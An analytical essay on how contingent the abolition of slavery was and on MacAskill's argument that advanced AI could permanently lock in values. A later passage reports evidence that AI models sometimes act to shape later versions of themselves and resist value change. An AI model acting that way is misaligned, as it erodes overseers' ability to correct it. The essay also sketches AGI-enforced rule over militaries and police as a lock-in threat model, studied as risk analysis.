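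British slavery ended much sooner, for two main reasons. The Reform Act of 1832 gave more people the vote and produced a Parliament far more open to abolitionists, although its drafters had other aims. And in late December 1831, enslaved people in Jamaica began a rebellion that convinced many Britons that keeping slavery would mean repeated bloodshed. The revolts and the campaign influenced each other. Arnott notes in *Examining the Interest* that the leaders of an earlier uprising, in Demerara in 1823, believed that Parliament had already voted to free them and that the colonists were hiding the news.

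Taylor argues that emancipation could have taken many decades longer. Two of its main campaigners, William Wilberforce and Zachary Macaulay, died between 1833 and 1838, and he suggests that if the law had not passed by then, the campaign might have stalled altogether. A long delay is plausible, but permanent failure is not, because Buxton was already leading the campaign in Parliament and the movement had survived many years of defeat by 1833. Brown agreed with an interviewer from 80,000 Hours that this persistence made success look less contingent, since the campaigners could keep trying until circumstances favoured them. He also accepted that the gradual spread of the vote in Western Europe helped to undermine slavery. So the date of British emancipation was highly contingent, but once the movement existed, some eventual victory was fairly likely.

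### Britain's influence, and what revolt and war did without it

Britain came out of the Napoleonic Wars in 1815 as the world's strongest power, and it used diplomacy and its navy against other countries' slave trades. Brown thinks that without this pressure Portugal, France and the Netherlands would probably have had no domestic movements against their own slave trades. The British campaign's worldwide effect therefore depended on a further piece of luck, which was that the movement arose in a country with a powerful navy. A similar campaign in Denmark could not have had the same worldwide effect.

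But Brown goes too far when he says that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. In Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, enslaved people began a revolution in 1791 and ended slavery themselves, long before Britain abolished even the slave trade. In the United States, Britain's example encouraged abolitionists, but ending slavery took a civil war.

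Schliesser objects to MacAskill's focus on moral entrepreneurs because of these cases. MacAskill defends this focus by saying that he wants to explain the surprising part of the history. He grants that a full account, including formerly enslaved campaigners such as Frederick Douglass and Harriet Tubman, would need its own book. In his *End Notes*, he also says that the revolts in Haiti, Demerara and Jamaica were all important in advancing the British antislavery cause.

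This answers the charge that he ignored revolt, but not the charge that he treats revolt mainly as an influence on British opinion. The Haitian rebels changed minds in London, but they also freed themselves. It is much harder to explain why their rebellion succeeded, when so many others had failed, than why enslaved people rebelled. By MacAskill's own test, Haiti deserved more of his attention, as did Lincoln and the Civil War, whose outcome was far from certain.

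The part of the objection that survives weakens MacAskill's claim that changing moral attitudes did much to end slavery. It also means that slavery could have ended in more than one way. If the British movement had never arisen, enslaved people would have gone on rebelling, and some of them might have won. But this does not make abolition look inevitable, since wars and revolutions can easily turn out differently.

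### How contingent was abolition?

It is hard to know whether the antislavery movement could have failed, because abolition spread in a single wave. *Inhuman Bondage*, a review in The Nation, reports Blackburn's caution that abolition, though international, took place "in national histories" and followed no single path. Historians can learn something from that variety about how abolition happened in different places, but they can't treat each country as an independent case. Brazilian politicians in 1850, for example, knew what Britain had done and had British warships off their coast.

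The *End Notes* list earlier attempts to abolish or limit slavery. In AD 17 Wang Mang, a minister who had seized the Chinese throne, abolished slavery to weaken landowning families. The Mughal emperor Akbar freed slaves in the sixteenth century, apparently because he was losing taxpayers and his officers were building private followings. The Yongzheng Emperor reduced several kinds of bondage in China in the 1720s for similar reasons. Slavery kept returning in China when new dynasties took power, which suggests that a ruler's decree does not last long without wider opposition to slavery. But these were all farming societies, so they provide little evidence of what a rich, liberal and industrial society would have done without the British campaign.

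Brown's own statements about contingency vary. In *Moral Capital* he calls the British movement "a historical accident" that "just as easily might never have occurred". He told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were "very unlikely", that the rise of a movement was the least likely part, and that success became "far more likely" once a movement existed. But in *Asterisk*, discussing today's worldwide consensus against slavery, he rejects inevitability and adds, "I'm not saying that it was unlikely or highly contingent".

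Most of this fits together if one separates two routes to abolition. Let *M* be the rise of the movement and *A* the abolition of slavery by some date. Then

P(*A*) = P(*M*) × P(*A* given *M*) + P(no *M*) × P(*A* given no *M*).

The book says that the movement's chance of arising was not high, and the podcast adds that the chance of abolition, given the movement, was much higher. These claims don't settle how likely abolition was overall, because that also depends on how likely slavery was to end without the movement. For illustration, suppose the movement had a 30 percent chance of arising and abolition would then have had a 90 percent chance. If slavery had a 10 percent chance of ending without the movement, the overall chance of abolition is 34 percent. If it had an 80 percent chance, the overall chance is 83 percent. Brown says in both interviews that nobody can know what would have happened.

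The remaining conflict, between "very unlikely" and "I'm not saying that it was unlikely", is partly due to the choice of date. Brown may think that abolition in the nineteenth century was improbable as seen from 1750, but that slavery had a fair chance of ending some other way before the present. His view that slavery could have lasted into the twentieth century fits this reading. But he also says in *Asterisk* that no country acted without British example or force. If that were true, today's consensus would depend very heavily on a movement he considers an accident, which is hard to reconcile with slavery having had a fair chance of ending some other way.

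MacAskill relies on Brown for a stronger claim than Brown clearly makes. He describes Brown as holding that abolition was highly contingent and that slavery might well have persisted to this day, but the passage he quotes from *Moral Capital* is about the antislavery movement. Brown supports the claims that abolition was not inevitable and that the movement could easily not have arisen, but he offers no settled view on whether slavery would still be legal without it.

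Brown and MacAskill also differ over what was contingent. Wyman-McCarthy observes that Brown stresses the unusual conditions that followed Britain's loss of the American colonies, while MacAskill stresses the choices that activists made. Both accept that abolition needed the right conditions and committed people, but the evidence favours Brown's emphasis. Benjamin Lay and other determined people condemned slavery for decades before the American Revolution and persuaded few people other than Quakers. Brown thinks that after the Revolution, Britain might have had an antislavery movement even without Clarkson.

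## From abolition to values fixed by advanced AI

Brown argues that British abolition owed much to the American Revolution, whose purpose was not to end slavery. If people can adopt good values so late, and if this depends so much on luck, there may be some we have yet to adopt. This matters less as long as later generations can correct the mistakes of earlier ones. MacAskill worries that AGI might permanently end their ability to do so.

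### How a delay becomes permanent

A change that is certain to come eventually can still come too late if values become fixed first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a society accepts slavery, an antislavery movement has a 0.2 percent chance of arising in any given year, and any such movement succeeds at once. The average wait for a movement is 500 years, and the chance that none arises in 2,500 years is below 1 percent. But the chance that none arises in the first 250 years is 0.998²⁵⁰, or about 61 percent, so if values stop changing in year 250, slavery has about a 61 percent chance of becoming permanent. If the society lasts a million years, its expected time with slavery is then about 600,000 years, compared with about 500 if values can keep changing.

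In this way, lock-in is a reply to Plant's point that even a delay of 300 years is short. But the reply depends on how rarely such movements arise. If the chance of one arising is 1 percent a year, the chance of none in 250 years is only 8 percent, and nobody can estimate the real yearly chance from a single wave of abolition. The reply depends just as much on when lock-in happens. If values stopped changing after ten years, even a society with a 1 percent yearly chance would have a 90 percent chance of no such movement arising before then.

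Movements also take time to succeed once they have started. British emancipation came forty-six years after the London committee formed. In a more recent interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that AI could drive a century of technological change in a decade, while human reasoning and institutions would not speed up to match. A campaign at the abolitionists' pace would still be decades from its goal at the end of that decade.

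MacAskill's own example of a wrong that might last in this way resembles slavery. In *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, he predicts that almost all future beings will be digital. Early decisions about their rights could persist because people who profit from owning AI systems won't want to give them up. He also expects companies to train their systems not to ask for rights. Enslaved people in Haiti and Jamaica could rebel whatever their owners wanted, and their rebellions mattered in the history of abolition. Such training would close off that route for AI systems. The comparison holds only if AI systems can have moral status, which remains an open question.

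### What counts as lock-in

MacAskill takes his definition of value lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in*, a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. On their definition, global value lock-in happens at a particular time if two conditions hold. Before that time, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values. Afterwards, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside that set.

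So lock-in doesn't require society to stop changing. Governments could rise and fall for thousands of years afterwards, provided that their values stayed within the smaller set. Lock-in is also a matter of degree, because nobody can say exactly how much smaller the set has to be. MacAskill now prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", which he uses for effects that could easily not have occurred, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably make the future better or worse. He notes in *Better Futures* (2025), the series that includes his Forethought essays, that these conditions match contingency, persistence and significance.

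### How advanced AI could fix values

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), another essay in the series, MacAskill first explains why values have kept changing. Rulers die, and they cannot choose the next generation's values or build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes. Rivals, inventions and disasters also upset their plans. He thinks technology could weaken or remove all these sources of change.

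MacAskill first imagines that one country, company or alliance dominates the world after AGI arrives and wants its constitution to last. It could train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It could then put this AGI in charge of the military and the police, which by then might consist largely of robots and other AI systems. Copies stored in several places would protect the AGI from destruction. The enforcing systems might still change as they learned, so the rulers would reload the original from time to time to check them. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in a similar way.

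Rulers might also stop dying. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, or train an AGI to imitate him closely, copies of him could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. Rulers who still died could design their successors, since most new beings would probably be AI systems whose preferences somebody had chosen. A dictator would not need to spy on a population designed to be loyal. Even in a free society, parents and developers might pass on their moral views unchanged, and moral progress may depend on newcomers who don't inherit those views.

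People might also edit their own minds. A religious zealot could choose never to doubt again. Someone who chose to obey a particular teacher, and to keep wanting to obey, would be unlikely to reverse the change.

Meanwhile, there would be fewer threats to those in power. A civilisation that had discovered nearly everything would face no new inventions, and better forecasting would help its leaders avoid mistakes. A dominant world power would have no serious foreign rivals. If several powers remained, defence might be so much easier than attack that none could conquer another. MacAskill thinks defence is more likely than not to have this advantage in conflicts between star systems, because attackers would have to cross many light years and defenders could probably see them coming. Whoever settled a star system first might therefore keep it indefinitely.

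These technologies need not all exist at the start. A government that is secure for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, and use those twenty to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a regime has a 10 percent chance of falling in each period. Its chance of surviving fifty periods is about 0.5 percent, and it will fall eventually. If it instead halves that risk each period, to 5 percent, then 2.5 percent and so on, it has an 81 percent chance of never falling.

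MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that fall to causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from humanity. The figure is his personal judgement, not a calculation, and it implies that most of the uncertainty will remain after 2100.

MacAskill's view has changed since 2022 mainly because he expects AGI much sooner. *What We Owe the Future* put the chance of AGI within fifty years at no lower than 10 percent. In 2025 he cited a forecast from the prediction website Metaculus that gave a 77 percent chance of AGI by 2045, and he told 80,000 Hours that he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He had earlier been sceptical that the present was an unusually important time in history.

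MacAskill does not mention abolition in *Persistent Path-Dependence*. His argument there about lock-in depends on what technology could do, and it would be just as strong or weak if slavery had been bound to end. The history of abolition is still a reason to distrust the values that people might lock in.

### From one case to values in general

Abolition alone cannot show that values in general are contingent, and Brown thinks that moral movements differ in how contingent they are. In *Will MacAskill*, a 2022 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, MacAskill listed feminism, liberalism and democracy alongside abolition as gains that the world could have lost. But these cases are not independent. If the antislavery movement was a lucky accident, the women's movement that grew out of it may have depended on the same accident. That makes the case of abolition more important, but it adds little evidence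 about other cases.

MacAskill's better argument for generalising from abolition is about incentives. If only one society among thousands has a growing economy, that society eventually makes up almost the whole world economy, so useful technology tends to prevail wherever it starts. He sees no equally strong pressure towards good values. This is plausible for values that make little difference to wealth or military strength. If Wright is correct that nineteenth-century industry could prosper with or without slavery, competition between economies would not have decided whether slavery survived. The argument is less plausible for values that help a society to grow or to win wars, because they spread along with its power.

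Even where values are contingent, people may be unable to steer them. MacAskill said on the podcast that if the Nazis had won the Second World War, people today would be congratulating themselves on their moral progress. The example shows how much values can depend on events, but few reformers can determine the outcome of a world war. The wars and revolutions that Schliesser found missing from MacAskill's account of abolition are similarly hard to steer.

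MacAskill's 2025 example of successful steering raises the same difficulty. He suggests that America's founders may turn out to have shaped the far future by writing liberal values into the Constitution, if the United States builds superintelligence first and AGI then enforces liberal institutions. But the same generation also unintentionally helped to set off the British antislavery movement, and MacAskill's argument requires effects that people can predict. Reformers can prepare to use an opportunity, as Clarkson and the Quakers did in the 1780s, but this is a lesser power than shaping a civilisation's values.

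Another objection is that values have always changed, so the effects of any reform will probably fade. MacAskill replies that a roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins, yet the ball always settles in one slot. This analogy shows only that past change does not guarantee future change. He still needs the mechanisms above to show that history is slowing down. His reply also weakens the lesson he draws from abolition, because if the coming period will be so unlike the past, the success of eighteenth-century campaigners is weaker evidence of what campaigners can achieve in it.

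It is also unclear how open to change today's societies are. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), Schliesser objects that MacAskill offers no measure of a society's plasticity, and elsewhere describes the modern world as culturally homogeneous. A good measure would help reformers, who should spend less effort on persuasion in a society whose values have already become hard to change than in one that is still open.

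### Could anyone lock values in?

Some people who take lock-in seriously admit that the case for it is incomplete. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, a proponent of the idea calls an earlier discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". The economist Robin Hanson goes further in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book on his own blog, Overcoming Bias.

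Hanson denies that immortality produces stable values. Clubs, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age, but people keep altering it and it "consistently rots". MacAskill's scheme of reloading an original AGI is a fair answer, because no nation can consult its actual founders. But somebody would first have to give the AGI exactly the right goals, and an unchanged original might have no clear answer to a situation its makers never imagined.

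A little evidence suggests that AI systems might resist change to their own values. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that models sometimes adjust their behaviour based on how it might affect later versions of themselves. A system that did this reliably would differ from the drifting organisations in Hanson's examples. But occasional attempts don't show that AI systems can preserve their values over the long term.

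A more ordinary kind of persistence may come from developers. In *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, Forethought argues that the behaviour companies specify for present models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones. OpenAI writes its specification for the next three months at most, and Anthropic expects to revise its own. Neither company is trying to set standards for the distant future, but if Forethought is right, they may partly do so.

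Hanson also argues that lock-in requires one power to take over the world, since immortal beings could just as easily compete with one another. He finds only one route to this in the book, a single AI quickly outgrowing everyone else, and considers it unlikely. Schliesser focuses on a different route, in which most of the great powers agree to set up a permanent institution, and calls the hope of such agreement utopian.

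MacAskill's 2025 essay partly answers both of them. He argues that if AI systems rapidly improve AI, even a small lead could become decisive, so one country or alliance could dominate without general agreement. Individual countries could also lock in values within their own borders. This possibility is weaker, because the effect would last only if the country kept its share of world power. MacAskill also grants in a note that ideas could spread between powers that could not conquer one another. Hanson adds that any ruler of Earth would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years, but bad values lasting that long would still justify MacAskill's concern.

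Values might become entrenched even without a ruler. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a loop in which language models learn people's beliefs, reinforce them through what they write, and then learn from the reinforced beliefs. The paper offers a mathematical model of this process and real-world evidence that the loop strengthens users' existing beliefs. It hypothesizes that a population will eventually converge on false beliefs, but leaves open how far forces that encourage exploration would counteract this. Such a loop could make it harder to spread unpopular moral ideas, such as Lay's in his time, but that would fall well short of making existing values permanent.

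### Keeping values open

MacAskill opposes locking in today's values. His ideal in the 2022 book is a "long reflection", perhaps lasting many centuries, in which people are safe from catastrophe and debate what a good society would be before they do anything irreversible. In the meantime, he favours free speech, political experiments and greater cultural diversity. He also suggests international norms to stop any one country from becoming too populous.

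Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, asked MacAskill whether a long reflection might be dangerous, since if present values are unusually good by luck, another thousand years of change could make them worse. MacAskill answered that moral change is not a random walk, because good arguments have some influence, though he called it "a weak force, unfortunately". His position therefore requires moral argument to be weak enough for slavery to have survived for centuries, yet strong enough to prevail given more time. Both can be true. In the invented society above, a movement with a 0.2 percent yearly chance of arising usually fails to arise within 250 years but almost always arises within 2,500. However, the example assumes that nothing undoes the change, and France restored slavery eight years after first abolishing it.

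Hanson objects that a body strong enough to protect the long reflection, or to limit competition between nations, could itself lock in values. He accepts that competition may make values converge in the long run but guesses that central regulation would do so much faster. MacAskill partly anticipates this objection in the book with his "lock-in paradox", the idea that people must lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. By 2025 he was warning more explicitly that building superintelligence through one leading country or one international project could end in autocracy. He wants power within any such arrangement to be widely distributed.

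He also proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution naturally expires after nineteen years. A more practical precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members started with interim agreements, began negotiating definitive ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. But an expiry date restrains a dominant power only if others are strong enough to enforce it.

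The same essay contains many other proposals, and MacAskill expects a good number to prove misguided or even harmful. Governments could require AI systems to refuse to help with coups, buy military AI from several suppliers, and delay claims to resources in space. The United States and China could agree to slow the most rapid stage of AI development, though each would have a reason to cheat. That stage might threaten the leaders of both countries. AI advisers might also help people reason better about moral questions.

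Preventing dictatorship looks like the soundest of these aims, because it doesn't depend on knowing which values are best. Dictators don't have to answer their critics, and people who seize that much power are more likely than others to be cruel.

In a review titled *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, Joshua Stein of Georgetown University reads MacAskill's remedies as a form of respect for future people. Stein takes the central idea to be that later generations will probably have greater insight, so the present one should not impose its judgements on them. Stein finds much of the book too confident for this modest outlook. For example, MacAskill credits longtermists with foresight for funding pandemic preparedness from 2015, although public health scholars had been warning of a severe pandemic since the mid-1990s.

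Stein also points out that openness is itself a controversial value, which later generations may regret, but still considers it the most prudent way to respect their autonomy. Abolition is an awkward case for this ideal because abolitionists wanted to end slavery for good, and few people today would want to keep the option of restoring it. Anyone who tries to keep the future open therefore has to decide which moral questions to treat as settled.
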